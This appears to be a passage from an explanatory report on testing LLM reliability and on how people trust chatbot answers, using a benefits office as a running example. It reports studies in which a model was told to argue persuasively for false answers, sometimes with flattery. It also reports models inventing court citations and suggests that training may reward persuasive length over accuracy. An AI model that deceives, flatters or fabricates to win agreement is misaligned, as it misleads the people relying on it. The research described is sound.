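Here m is the number of wordings per question, and ρ is the correlation between results for the same question, from 0 (independent) to 1 (identical). In the earlier example of 100 questions in five wordings, where 20 questions had mixed results, ρ is about 0.6, so the 500 answers carry about as much information as 147 independent ones. The formula is an approximation, and Kaur recommends a statistical model of the groups for the final bound. Paraphrases are useful for measuring robustness to wording, but an office that wants a tighter bound on the failure rate should write more questions.

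Grouping can be hard to spot in published results. *Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement* (2026) describes a system that turns plain English into formal engineering models. An automatic checker returned error messages until the output conformed to the rules, as it did in all 604 cases. The paper concludes that the failure rate is below about 0.5% for this mix of cases. But the cases covered four language models, and 604 is four times 151, so each model probably received the same 151 prompts. If the models tend to struggle with the same prompts, the upper limit on the failure rate should be higher than 0.5%.

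Developers' reports can also leave the unit of measurement unclear. Kaur cites Anthropic's report on Claude 2, an old model. On four of 328 test prompts, the model gave a response more harmful than a reference refusal. Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but did not publish how many of those were harmful. Readers can therefore estimate the share of prompts that can lead to a harmful response, but not how often users would receive one.

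### Errors over many steps

An agent that processes a claim might take 50 steps, such as opening files, looking up rules and updating records. If each step has a 99% chance of success, errors are independent and nobody corrects them, the chance of completing the whole task is

0.99⁵⁰ = 0.605, or about 60%

To complete 99% of tasks, the agent could fail on only about 0.02% of steps. Establishing that would take about 14,900 steps without a failure. Testing 299 complete tasks takes about as many steps (299 × 50 = 14,950) and doesn't require the steps within a task to be independent. *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* tests whole tasks this way. Each test is a text with about 43,700 events, and the model passes only if it reads every event correctly.

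Multiplying the success rates of each step can underestimate how many tasks an agent completes. If the agent notices and repairs half its errors, it completes 78% of the tasks. It also completes more when the errors are concentrated in some of the tasks. If half the tasks cause no errors and each step of the others fails 2% of the time, the average error rate is still 1% per step, but the agent completes 68% of the tasks.

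When one agent checks another, multiplying their miss rates can greatly underestimate how often both miss a problem. If each misses 1% of problems and their failures are independent, both miss only one in 10,000. But *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* cites experiments in which agents running on the same model tended to fail together. If the checker misses half of what the first agent missed, both miss one in 200. The survey therefore advises against multiplying the reliabilities of components without evidence that they fail independently.

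### Testing on the questions people ask

A test result applies to the mix of questions in the test. Software engineers use the term "operational profile" for a list of the kinds of task users bring, with the share of each. If the office's test contains no questions from self-employed claimants, the model could fail on every question they ask and still have a perfect score. Kaur points out that a perfect score then puts no upper limit on failures in use, however many tests were run.

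Kaur compared two popular sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real user queries. By one measure of similarity, the test prompts scored 0.18 against each other but only 0.057 against the real queries. They are therefore a poor basis for claims about everyday failures. The low score doesn't make them bad tests of deliberate misuse, because the real queries came from ordinary use.

An office can often keep its old test results and change their weights, as *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) proposes. Suppose a model correctly answered 95% of 80 questions about payment rates and 65% of 20 questions about overlapping claims, for an overall score of 89%. If claimants ask about the two topics equally often, the weighted score is 80%. But reweighting can't make up for too few test questions. With 13 right answers out of 20, the true success rate on overlapping claims could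 plausibly be anywhere from 41% to 85%.

### A method that combines tests, usage and prior beliefs

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, build the operational profile into the estimate. They define reliability as the chance that a model succeeds on all of the next n tasks, when those tasks follow the profile. This is a harder standard than a low failure rate. In the simplest version of their calculation, an assessor who starts out regarding every success rate as equally likely and then sees N clean tests should expect the next n tasks to be clean with probability

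(N + 1) / (N + 1 + n)

After 299 clean tests, the chance of getting through the next 300 questions without an error is 300/600, or only 50%.

The full method starts with the number of tests and right answers for each kind of task. The researchers divided tasks into two domains, coding and reasoning, each with two subdomains. The assessor also supplies the operational profile, as weights that add up to 1 within each domain and across domains. To set the weights, an office could log its questions, count each type and update the weights as usage changes.

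The assessor also states a prior belief as a range rather than a single estimate, which is why the title includes the word "imprecise". For example, the assessor might expect a success rate of 80 to 90% on reasoning tasks and give that belief as much weight as 30 to 100 earlier observations. The calculation then runs for many starting points within these ranges. The paper illustrates this with a coin that lands heads three times in ten flips. It gives a range of 0.31 to 0.38 for the average estimate of the chance of heads, but the starting beliefs it lists allow 0.29 to 0.43.

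Within a domain, the method assumes that success rates cluster around a shared average, so a subdomain with few tests borrows information from its neighbour. It treats the domains themselves as independent. It then combines the success rates using the profile:

domain success rate = Σ (subdomain weight × subdomain success rate)

model success rate p = Σ (domain weight × domain success rate)

reliability over n tasks = pⁿ

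The output is a band of probability distributions, whose width reflects both the limited number of tests and the range of starting beliefs.

The clearest worked example changes only the profile. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues tested models on yes-or-no reading questions from BoolQ and multiple-choice reading questions from RACE-H. GPT-4o got 90.9% right on BoolQ and 55.2% on RACE-H, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 90% and 84%. The table shows the simple weighted average of those scores under three profiles, without the bands.

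| Share of RACE-H questions in use | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 87% | 89% |
| 51.7% | 72% | 87% |
| 90% | 59% | 85% |

GPT-4o's expected success rate varies by 28 points across the profiles, even though neither model changed. The relative difference grows over several tasks. If these rates were exact, GPT-4o's chance of ten successes in a row would fall from 26% under the first profile to 0.5% under the last. A buyer who knows only the average score couldn't tell which of these rates applies.

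The case for the more elaborate parts of the method is weaker. In a simulation with 1,900 tests and a true success rate of 58.6%, a simple method without linked subdomains or ranges was off by 1.3 points when it weighted tasks by test set size, and by 0.8 points when it used the true profile. The new method with the wrong profile was off by 1.1 to 1.5 points, depending on the starting belief. These differences are small and come from an artificial example, but they suggest that an office should first find out what its claimants ask.

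The method also assumes that tasks are independent, as when each begins in a fresh session. A claimant's follow-up questions depend on the earlier answers, so the office would have to count the whole conversation as one task. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues acknowledge that agents with lasting memory need a different statistical model. They also assume that the grader never makes a mistake.

### When the grader is a model

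Many tests use a language model to mark the answers, because people are slow and expensive. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show how its mistakes distort the score. Let θ be the true accuracy, q₁ the share of right answers that the grader accepts, and q₀ the share of wrong answers that it rejects. The measured score is then, on average,

measured score = θ × q₁ + (1 − θ) × (1 − q₀)

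With q₁ = 0.9 and q₀ = 0.7, a model that is 95% accurate scores 87%, while one that is 60% accurate scores 66%. The grader makes good models look worse and bad ones look better. If its error rates are known, the equation can be solved for the true accuracy:

θ = (measured score + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

For the first model this gives (0.87 + 0.7 − 1) / 0.6 = 0.95, as it should.

Estimating the grader's two error rates requires answers that people have also marked, which adds uncertainty. Suppose people mark 100 right and 100 wrong answers, and the grader then marks an unlimited number of others. Lee and colleagues' formula gives a corrected score of 95% a margin of error of about 9 points. If people marked 200 of the model's answers directly, the margin would be about 3 points. Correction works better when the grader is more accurate and when the tested model's accuracy is closer to 50%.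 On a benchmark of human preferences between chatbot answers, none of the seven graders that Lee and colleagues examined gave more precise results than the same amount of human marking, though one did on an easier benchmark.

Grader errors also affect a test that allows no failures. If the grader misses 30% of wrong answers, the office needs about 427 straight passes instead of 299 to claim a failure rate below 1%. If it wrongly rejects 1% of right answers, even a perfect model has only a 5% chance of passing all 299 tests. Staff should review every reported failure and a sample of the passes.

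Comparing two models is riskier still, because a grader may be better at judging one than the other. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had two graders mark biology answers from small Gemma and Qwen models. One grader's q₀ + q₁ − 1 was 0.38 for Qwen but only 0.09 for Gemma, where 0 is chance level. The correction divides by this number, so at 0.09 a small mistake in the error rates grows about elevenfold. When Fiedler used the same error rates for both models, one corrected comparison put the less accurate model ahead with confidence.

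A grader can also grade the same answer differently from run to run. Schroeder and Wood-Doughty (2024), in *Can You Trust LLM Judgments?*, had three models grade the same answers 100 times. Agreement among them ranged from 0.167 to 1, though in half the runs it was between 0.40 and 0.47. These graders are old, but the check is worth repeating with new ones.

### Monitoring and rare, severe harm

A pass is valid only until the system changes. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* recommends recording every change to the model, prompt, documents or tools and retesting whatever the change could affect. If the supplier updates the model every month, an office that wants to keep its 1% claim may need to run 299 new tests every month.

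Between updates, staff can check a random sample of answers, but they have to decide how many errors should raise an alarm. Suppose the clerk checks 20 answers a day and raises an alarm at the first error. If the error rate jumps from 1% to 5%, she has a 64% chance of noticing on the first day. But she will also raise a false alarm on 18% of days when the rate is still 1%. Waiting for more errors reduces false alarms but delays the response to a real problem.

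Error counts also need to be divided by the amount of use. The survey analyses reports from California, where companies testing self-driving cars had to record each time a car left autonomous mode. From December 2017 to November 2019, Waymo had 224 such events and Zoox had 58, but Waymo's rate was lower, at 0.08 per 1,000 miles compared with Zoox's 0.59. An office that counts complaints about its model without counting the questions answered could similarly misjudge the model's reliability.

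An error rate is a poor measure of harm when a few errors cause most of it. The survey estimates risk as the probability of a violation times its average severity, and warns that agents' failures are often heavy-tailed, meaning that most are harmless but some are catastrophic. Suppose 1% of the model's answers are wrong, and that of every 100 wrong answers, 99 cost €10 each and one costs €50,000. The rare errors then account for 98% of the total cost, but a test of 299 questions has only a 3% chance of including one.

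More random testing is an inefficient way to find such errors. The survey recommends testing the conditions most likely to cause severe failures, such as corrupted records or broken tools, and checking that the system can detect and undo the damage. It also recommends limiting early use to tasks that a person confirms, and blocking irreversible actions until the controls have worked in practice. This makes sense for the benefits office because blocking the €50,000 errors is probably easier than proving they almost never happen.

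### What standards and the law require

Neither of the best-known official frameworks sets a numerical pass mark. The US standards agency NIST published its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. It divides the work of managing risk into governing, mapping the context of use, measuring risks and managing them. Under "measure", organisations should demonstrate that a system is valid and reliable, document the limits of that evidence and monitor the system in use. Organisations decide for themselves how much risk to accept.

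Article 15 of the EU AI Act is binding law, but it applies only to "high-risk" systems. These must achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. They must also be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, for example through backups. Providers must state in the instructions for use how accurate the system is and how they measured it. The high-risk category includes systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits. It would probably cover a model that assesses claims for a benefits office in the EU, but might not cover a tool that only explains the rules to a clerk.

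These duties do not apply yet. The EU postponed them in an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley (2026). They now start on 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act, which include benefits decisions (*Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas). For AI built into regulated products, they start on 2 August 2028, the trade publication ComplexDiscovery reports.

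Other parts of the Act already apply. They ban certain practices, require developers to document their general-purpose models, and require chatbots to disclose that they are AI unless this is obvious. None of these rules sets a minimum accuracy for an answer about benefits.

It is reasonable that there is no universal pass mark, since the right one depends on the task and how much harm errors would do. But a provider could comply with the duty to state accuracy by publishing a figure from an easy mix of questions, so a buyer should also ask for the mix, the number of independent tests and the grader's error rates.

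## How accurate models perform in people's hands

Most of the tests described so far give a model a complete question and grade its answer. A claimant using a model in a benefits office has to decide what to tell it and what to do with its reply. If she leaves out her partner's income or overlooks the one sentence that applies to her, she can end up with the wrong idea even though the model scored well on the office's test.

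Testing this requires real people, and the most detailed experiment comes from medicine, where the public already uses models heavily. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) cites a poll in which 32% of American adults had asked a general chatbot for health information in the past year. ChatGPT alone receives more than 40 million healthcare questions a day, according to Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*.

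### An experiment with 1,298 people

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested whether chatbots help people decide what to do about a health problem. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios and agreed on the right level of care for each, on a five-point scale from self-care to an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms.

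The researchers then recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and gave each one or two scenarios. Participants had to choose a level of care and name every condition they thought relevant. Three groups, assigned at random, used a chatbot based on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, which searches the internet before it answers. A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or the National Health Service website. Each group gave 600 responses. The researchers also gave the scenarios and questions directly to the models.

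| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 94.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 alone | 99.2% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ alone | 90.8% | 55.5% |
| People using one of these models | below 34.5% | below 44.2% |

The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users, which puts the control group's success rate at about 48% at most. The groups did not differ significantly in choosing the right level of care. About 43% of all responses on that question were right, compared with 20% for random guessing, and people in every group tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

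The study's best-known result, the fall from 95% to under 35%, probably exaggerates the loss. Bean and colleagues counted an answer as correct if it included any condition on the doctors' list, which favours longer answers. People listed only 1.33 conditions on average, while a model asked for all the relevant conditions can easily list several.

The level of care is a fairer comparison because it allowed only one answer. The models alone averaged 56.3%, about 13 points more than their users, though for Llama 3 the difference was not statistically significant. The models were wrong nearly half the time about the decision that matters most to a patient, and perfect communication with users would not have fixed that. *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople* (Kopka, von Kalckreuth and Feufel, 2025) reviewed 19 studies of such decisions and also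 found a modest advantage for models, which were right 57.8 to 76.0% of the time, compared with 47.3 to 62.4% for laypeople.

### Where the information was lost

Bean and colleagues searched the conversations for the names of conditions. The models named a relevant one in about 69% of conversations, compared with 95% when they were given the full scenario. Fewer than 35% of participants listed a relevant condition in their answer, so roughly half the people whose chatbot had named one didn't list any.

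The first loss happened partly because people left out relevant details. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the user's first message contained only part of the necessary information. In seven of those 16, the user mentioned more symptoms later. These omissions are the resolvable shortfall in Majumdar's reliability ceiling.

The models also made mistakes. One recommended a partial American phone number and the Australian emergency line in the same conversation. Two users described symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain that needs emergency treatment, in very similar messages and received opposite advice. The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026) printed one exchange, in which the user reported a terrible headache, a stiff neck and pain from light. GPT-4o suggested a migraine or tension headache and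 advised rest in a dark, quiet room. The other user was correctly told to seek emergency care.

The second loss was larger. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of these suggestions were correct. Of the conditions in users' final answers, 38.7% were correct, so users chose little better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random.

One reason may be that laypeople can't tell a good medical answer from a mediocre one. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), five doctors and ten laypeople rated answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. The doctors' ratings differed clearly between the three models, while the laypeople rated all of them favourably. The laypeople also found ChatGPT's answers harder to understand when the doctors had rated them as more accurate and complete. Ten mostly young lay raters are too few to be conclusive, but the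 result fits Bean and colleagues' findings. Two of their participants seem to have judged the chatbot as they would a person, one noting that it "seemed pretty confident". Another used a better method, holding back a detail and later testing the chatbot's suggestions against it.

### Whether tests without people could have predicted this

Bean and colleagues checked whether two tests that are easier to run would have revealed the problem. The first used 236 multiple-choice questions from medical licensing exams, chosen to cover the same conditions. The models usually reached the pass mark of about 60%. In several cases, a model scored more than 80% on the questions for a scenario, but fewer than 20% of its users got that scenario right.

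The second was a simulation in which GPT-4o played the patient and chatted with each of the three models. These simulated patients did much better than real people, naming a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and choosing the right level of care 57.3% of the time. They also behaved too uniformly. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right level of care or none did.

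The simulation was little help even in identifying which scenarios people found hard. In scenarios where simulated patients scored 10 points higher on choosing the level of care, real people scored only about 2 to 3 points higher. For naming conditions, the simulated and real scores were unrelated. Fan and colleagues also used a language model as the user in HalluHard, so that benchmark may miss similar problems. The benefits office would therefore learn more from a trial with actual claimants than from many conversations with a model playing a claimant.

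### Evidence from newer models

The participants used the chatbots between August and October 2024, and all three models are now obsolete. Newer models are presumably more accurate on medical questions, but that alone would not prevent the second loss, which happened after the chatbot had named a relevant condition.

The evidence on newer models is mostly indirect. In Gavi's *Why AI health chatbots won’t make you better at diagnosing yourself*, one of the study's researchers writes that studies of newer versions suggest the same problems remain. One of those studies may be a test of ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched in January 2026. ChatGPT Health advised waiting 24 to 48 hours in more than half of the emergencies, according to *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026). But the test involved no real patients, and a partial repeat with models such as GPT-5.2 and Claude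 Opus 4.6 suggests that the exam-style format caused some of the failures (*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, 2026).

*SymptomAI* (Breda and Sunshine, 2026), a much larger study, did involve people with real symptoms. Google randomly assigned 13,917 people to one of five chatbots, all based on Gemini Flash 2.0. Four asked follow-up questions, and the fifth let the user lead the conversation, as ordinary chatbots do. Two weeks later, participants reported any diagnosis they had since received from a healthcare provider. Each of the four chatbots had included that diagnosis among its five suggestions significantly more often than the fifth had.

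Three clinicians also read the conversations, wrote their own lists of possible diagnoses and ranked one another's lists alongside the chatbot's without knowing whose was whose. The chatbot's list came first 53.3% of the time, against the one third expected by chance. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the clinicians, who worked from transcripts and could not ask their own questions.

The Google study suggests that a model can reduce the first loss by interviewing the user. Doctors have long done the same. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* cites a classic study in which the referral letter and the patient's history were enough to reach the eventual diagnosis for 66 of 80 new patients. In the four studies behind *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025), which had 163 participants in total, people valued a chatbot that asked for details, even when this delayed the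 answer by several turns. A benefits chatbot could likewise ask about working hours and a partner's income before it discusses the housing payment.

But Breda and Sunshine report how good the chatbot's list was, not what people did with it, so their results provide little evidence about the second loss.

### When the user is an expert

Doctors make better use of a model's answers than the public did, though they still fail to benefit from some of them. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, gave 46 doctors working in dermatology 16 multiple-choice questions each. The doctors answered alone, then saw an answer with cited sources from a system built on Llama 4 Scout, and could change their own answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. This table, calculated from the published counts, divides their 736 decisions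 by whether the doctor's first answer and the system's answer were correct.

| Doctor's first answer | Model's answer | Decisions | Right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 473 | 467 |
| Right | Wrong | 48 | 31 |
| Wrong | Right | 171 | 110 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 44 | 0 |

The model was right in 644 of the 736 cases (87.5%), so the doctors would have done better by accepting every answer it gave. They saved 31 right answers by resisting bad advice, but lost 17 by accepting bad advice and another 61 by rejecting good advice.

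In this experiment, the doctors lost more right answers by underusing the model than by relying on it too much. Chanda and colleagues emphasise the danger of accepting wrong answers, which the doctors did more often when they thought a cited source supported the model. A wrong treatment may do more harm than a missed improvement.

The doctors also had an easier task than the public. Each question was complete, so nobody could leave out a symptom, and the model gave one answer instead of several spread through a conversation. Bean and colleagues cite two earlier studies with less encouraging results, in which the AI did better alone than doctors did with its help. In one, radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI than without it. In the other, doctors using a language model diagnosed cases only marginally better than doctors without one.

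A model can also help without supplying the answer. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026), a model facilitated the discussions of some groups but not others. Of the 92 groups with a model facilitator, 52 reached the correct decision (56.5%), compared with 15 of the 46 groups without one (32.6%). The size of the benefit is uncertain, because the odds of a correct decision with the model could plausibly be anywhere from 1.3 to 5.6 times the odds without it.

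### Whether people check

Laura O'Laughlin, Simon Blanchard and Aaron Garvey argue in the journal *Current Opinion in Psychology* that researchers often confuse skepticism (recognising that an answer may be wrong), verification (checking it against another source) and reliance (using it in a decision). Analysis Group (2026), the consulting firm where O'Laughlin works, summarises their review. The distinction matters for preventing mistakes because a warning might help a clerk who doesn't doubt a wrong answer but would not help one who has no time to check it.

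Surveys differ widely on how often people check a language model's output. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, around the end of 2024. Of those who used language models, 38% said they always verified the output, 51% selectively and 11% never. The paper also cites a global study by the accounting firm KPMG and the University of Melbourne, in which 66% of employees relied on output without verifying it and more than half reported mistakes at work from relying on it too much. In a survey by EY, another accounting firm, fewer than a third of users regularly checked the output, and in Germany 27% did.

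These results can all be true. Someone who checks facts for an essay but not for a recipe would count among the 51% and could also honestly say she relies on unchecked output. The samples differ too. Ryser and colleagues recruited through their university, LinkedIn and email, and about a quarter of their participants were students, so it is doubtful that the results represent people from similar backgrounds, as they suggest.

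People also misreport their own habits. Some participants who said they always verified the output also said they accepted the model's summaries uncritically. They may not have thought summaries needed checking, although a summary can leave out or change a fact as easily as any other answer.

People who check only some answers often choose the wrong ones. One participant verified answers only when they seemed wrong or unclear, and another followed a gut feeling. Of those who had noticed hallucinations, 58% said they recognized them by their poor content. Checking this way catches implausible errors but misses the dangerous ones, which look like the rest of the answer. If a model invents an exemption for carers and gives it an ordinary-sounding name, nothing about it will prompt a clerk to look it up. The 68% of participants who reported encountering a hallucination therefore include only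 those who noticed one.

Ryser and colleagues nevertheless recommend intuition as a check where proper verification isn't feasible, while warning that it can create false confidence. Intuition is some help to an expert who would recognise a strange rule, but much less to a claimant who has never read the regulations. She is also the person least able to verify the answer in other ways.

### Invented citations in court

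Some unchecked errors have ended up in court filings. Riana Pfefferkorn analysed the AI Hallucination Cases database, which collects such cases, for Stanford Law School. She calls it a scandal that AI tools have failed so many people representing themselves (quoted in Willison, 2025). These people have the most reason to use a free tool, even though they are the least trained to recognise a false precedent.

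Professionals with more resources have made similar mistakes. Willison also notes that the consulting firm Deloitte agreed to refund part of its fee for a $440,000 report to the Australian government. The report contained several errors, and Deloitte admitted using generative AI to help produce it.

A database like this can't give an error rate, because it contains only the errors that somebody caught, and nobody knows how many filings involved AI. Errors in court filings are also unusually likely to be caught, because the other side has a strong motive to look up every citation and can establish definitively whether a case exists. No opposing side checks a letter from a benefits office, so an invented rule in it could go unnoticed for years.

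### Use without trust

People keep using models they say they don't trust. In the Anthropic survey of more than 80,000 people, unreliability was the most common concern. In the study by Ryser and colleagues, 31% of participants reported a significant loss of trust because of hallucinations, but only two said they now used models less as a supporting tool. A few others went back to Google to look things up. One participant had become more suspicious but used ChatGPT just as much as before.

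This can be perfectly sensible. Suppose the clerk believes that the model is right only 70% of the time. Looking up a rule takes her ten minutes, while checking the model's answer against the passage it points to takes three. When the answer turns out to be wrong, she also needs the ten minutes. On average, using the model takes

3 + 0.3 × 10 = 6 minutes

She should therefore use the model for every question, and she could still truthfully say in a survey that she doesn't trust it. On a busy day, she might skip the check. Her use of the model and her stated trust wouldn't change, but the model's errors would then reach claimants.

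A single survey question also averages over very different tasks. One of Ryser and colleagues' participants trusted the information completely when a mistake didn't matter, but only 70 to 80% when it had to be correct. The survey can even change the answer. Two participants who apparently hadn't known about hallucinations lost trust when they saw the example in the questionnaire, and one said every answer they had ever received now felt insecure. Ventura and colleagues found that people have trouble separating their trust in a prediction from its likely accuracy.

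Chanda and colleagues directly measured what doctors do with a model's good and bad advice, which even a precise measure of trust would not show. Doctors switched to the model's answer 64.3% of the time when it was right and their first answer was wrong, and kept their own answer 64.6% of the time when they were right and the model was wrong. The benefits office could measure the same two rates by giving its clerks old questions with known answers, including some the model had got wrong, and recording each clerk's answer before and after seeing the model's.

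## What makes people trust an answer

If the benefits office records how often its clerks switch to the model's answer, it will know whether they accept the right answers, but not why they believe one answer and doubt another. To find out why, researchers change one feature of an answer, such as its length or tone, and see whether people judge it differently.

### Measuring the trust gap

To measure the trust gap, a tester asks people how likely each answer is to be right:

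trust gap = average estimate that an answer is right − share of answers that are right

A negative gap means that people underestimate the model.

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 Americans to estimate the probability that a language model's answers were right. Each participant read 40 questions, along with the model's answer and explanation for each. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered academic multiple-choice questions, and GPT-4o mini answered trivia. All three models are now obsolete. The researchers also calculated each model's confidence from its token probabilities, but did not show it to participants.

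The table compares this confidence with people's estimates. The "matched wording" columns show the results for explanations whose wording matched the model's own confidence.

| | ECE: model | ECE: people | ECE: people, matched wording | AUROC: model | AUROC: people | AUROC: people, matched wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.104 | 0.264 | 0.150 | 0.751 | 0.589 | 0.694 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.154 | 0.291 | 0.225 | 0.746 | 0.602 | 0.652 |
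| GPT-4o mini | 0.141 | 0.165 | 0.111 | 0.781 | 0.593 | 0.689 |

The trust gap can't be larger than the expected calibration error (ECE), because the ECE counts both overestimates and underestimates. The gap was at most 26 points for GPT-3.5 and 29 for PaLM 2. It was probably close to those limits, because most of the error on the multiple-choice questions came from people overestimating the models.

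These gaps may be larger than in ordinary use because the researchers picked equal numbers of questions from each level of model confidence, which made the set unusually hard. GPT-4o mini got 63% of the selected trivia questions right, compared with 85% of the larger sample they came from. Someone who assumed from experience that such a model is right 80% of the time would have a trust gap of 17 points on the selected questions and −5 points on the larger sample.

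The result for discrimination is more worrying because the difficulty of the questions doesn't explain it. The models' own confidence was higher for a right answer than for a wrong one about three-quarters of the time. People's estimates were higher for the right answer only about 59% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The printed formula counts ties as failures, and people tend to repeat round numbers, so their true score may be somewhat higher. Even so, the models' token probabilities contained information about likely errors that people didn't get from the models' explanations.

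Participants who rated themselves as knowledgeable about a topic were no better at judging the model's answers on it.

### Longer explanations

Some participants saw explanations in three lengths. The median length was 64 to 115 words for the long ones and 24 to 34 for the short ones, depending on the model. The shortest version was a bare statement of about nine words, such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]."

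People were more confident in an answer when its explanation was longer, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their average AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the bare statement. So if a clerk finds a three-paragraph answer about housing payments more convincing than a one-line answer, they are probably responding to its length.

Steyvers and colleagues suggest that training may have encouraged this style, though their study did not test this. Developers often train models on people's choices between pairs of answers, and people tend to choose the longer, more detailed one. A model could therefore learn to write explanations that convince people whether or not the answer is right.

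Matching the wording to the model's confidence clearly helped people judge the answers, but it did not help them answer the multiple-choice questions correctly. They chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. People can learn from a hedge that an answer is doubtful without learning the right one. The clerk is better off than these participants because she can look up the regulations.

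### Advisers that are always right or always wrong

People might also learn how far to trust a model by using it. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested this in four experiments. Participants answered 30 two-option questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, and rated their confidence. One question asked when a sourdough starter that doubles every day reaches half its day-10 size (the answer is day 9, but day 5 is tempting). In the first two experiments, participants got 49% of the questions right, about the same as guessing.

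They then discussed five of the questions with an "advisor", for up to five minutes each, and could change their answers. The advisor was usually a language model, which the researchers told to argue for an assigned answer and allowed to say false things. In the first four chats, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the participant's group. It agreed with the participant in two of these and disagreed in the other two. Some groups saw the correct answer after each chat.

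In the fifth chat the adviser always disagreed with the participant. The table shows how many participants ended up choosing its answer.

| Experiment | Feedback | Average confidence before the fifth chat | Adviser had always been right | Right half the time | Never right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 21% | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | No | 23% | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 | Yes | 95% | 67% | not tested | 21% |
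| 3 | No | 95% | 38% | not tested | 48% |
| 4, AI adviser | Yes | 90% | 90% | 55% | not tested |
| 4, human adviser | Yes | 90% | 51% | 45% | not tested |

The first two experiments had 123 and 128 students from one American university. People followed the adviser less if it had been wrong before, but only when they received feedback. However, the researchers had picked a question the participant was unsure about for the fifth chat, so almost any argument might have persuaded them.

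The third experiment, with 420 students, was a harder test. The researchers randomly decided who got feedback, and for the fifth chat they picked the question that each participant had answered correctly with the most confidence. In that chat, the adviser always argued for the wrong answer, so everyone who followed it gave up a right one. With feedback, 67% followed the adviser that had always been right until then, and 21% followed the one that had always been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that is not statistically significant, so these participants could not tell the two advisers apart.

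The 67% shows that well-founded trust can also lead to mistakes. By the fifth chat, feedback had shown these participants that the adviser had been right all four times and that they themselves had been confidently wrong twice. Switching to its answer was reasonable, but on this question it was a mistake. A clerk could similarly accept a model's first error because its earlier answers had all been right.

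Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in language models starts high and is lost rather than gained. They have good evidence that it starts high. In the fourth experiment, people who disagreed with the AI adviser in the first chat switched to its answer 83% of the time, before it had any track record. The evidence that trust isn't gained is weaker. In the third experiment, people followed the always-right adviser much more often when feedback had confirmed its record (67%) than when it hadn't (38%). The researchers also acknowledge that their planned comparison in the fourth experiment was flawed, because the adviser argued for the truth more often in the first chats than in the last. In a fairer comparison they made afterwards, a good record raised the AI adviser's success from 74% to 90%.

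### AI advisers compared with people and hints

The fourth experiment recruited American adults online, and 263 of them received advice, 123 from another participant and the rest from GPT-5. Across all five chats, participants ended up with their adviser's answer 83% of the time when the adviser was GPT-5 and 65% of the time when it was a person. A good record helped the AI adviser much more than the human one.

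This does not show that people would trust a chatbot over an expert. The human advisers had no special knowledge of the questions and had to defend answers the researchers assigned at random. Even when their assigned answer was right, they made false statements in 35% of chats, compared with 5% for GPT-5. GPT-5's messages were also about four times as long as theirs. For a claimant, the relevant comparison would be with an experienced benefits adviser, which the study did not test.

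The third experiment measured how much the model's arguments contributed to misleading people. Some participants had no chat and saw only a one-line message from "the LLM Assistant" naming one answer as correct. On the fifth question, 17% of them switched to the wrong answer, compared with 42% of those who had a chat.

Flattery may have been part of this. When the AI adviser disagreed with a participant, its odds of persuading them were about 2.5 times as high if its first message included flattery, after adjusting for features of the participant's opening message. The researchers did not vary flattery at random, so it may not have been the cause. People who enjoy effortful thinking were harder to persuade, but people who rated themselves as experts in physics, logic or probability were not.

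### What people notice without feedback

People had some ability to detect false arguments. In the first four chats of the third experiment, participants who received no feedback and disagreed with the adviser switched to its answer 81% of the time when it was right and 48% of the time when it was wrong. But resisting a false argument didn't make them more sceptical of the adviser later. They may have been sure enough of their own answer to keep it, but not sure enough to conclude that the adviser was unreliable.

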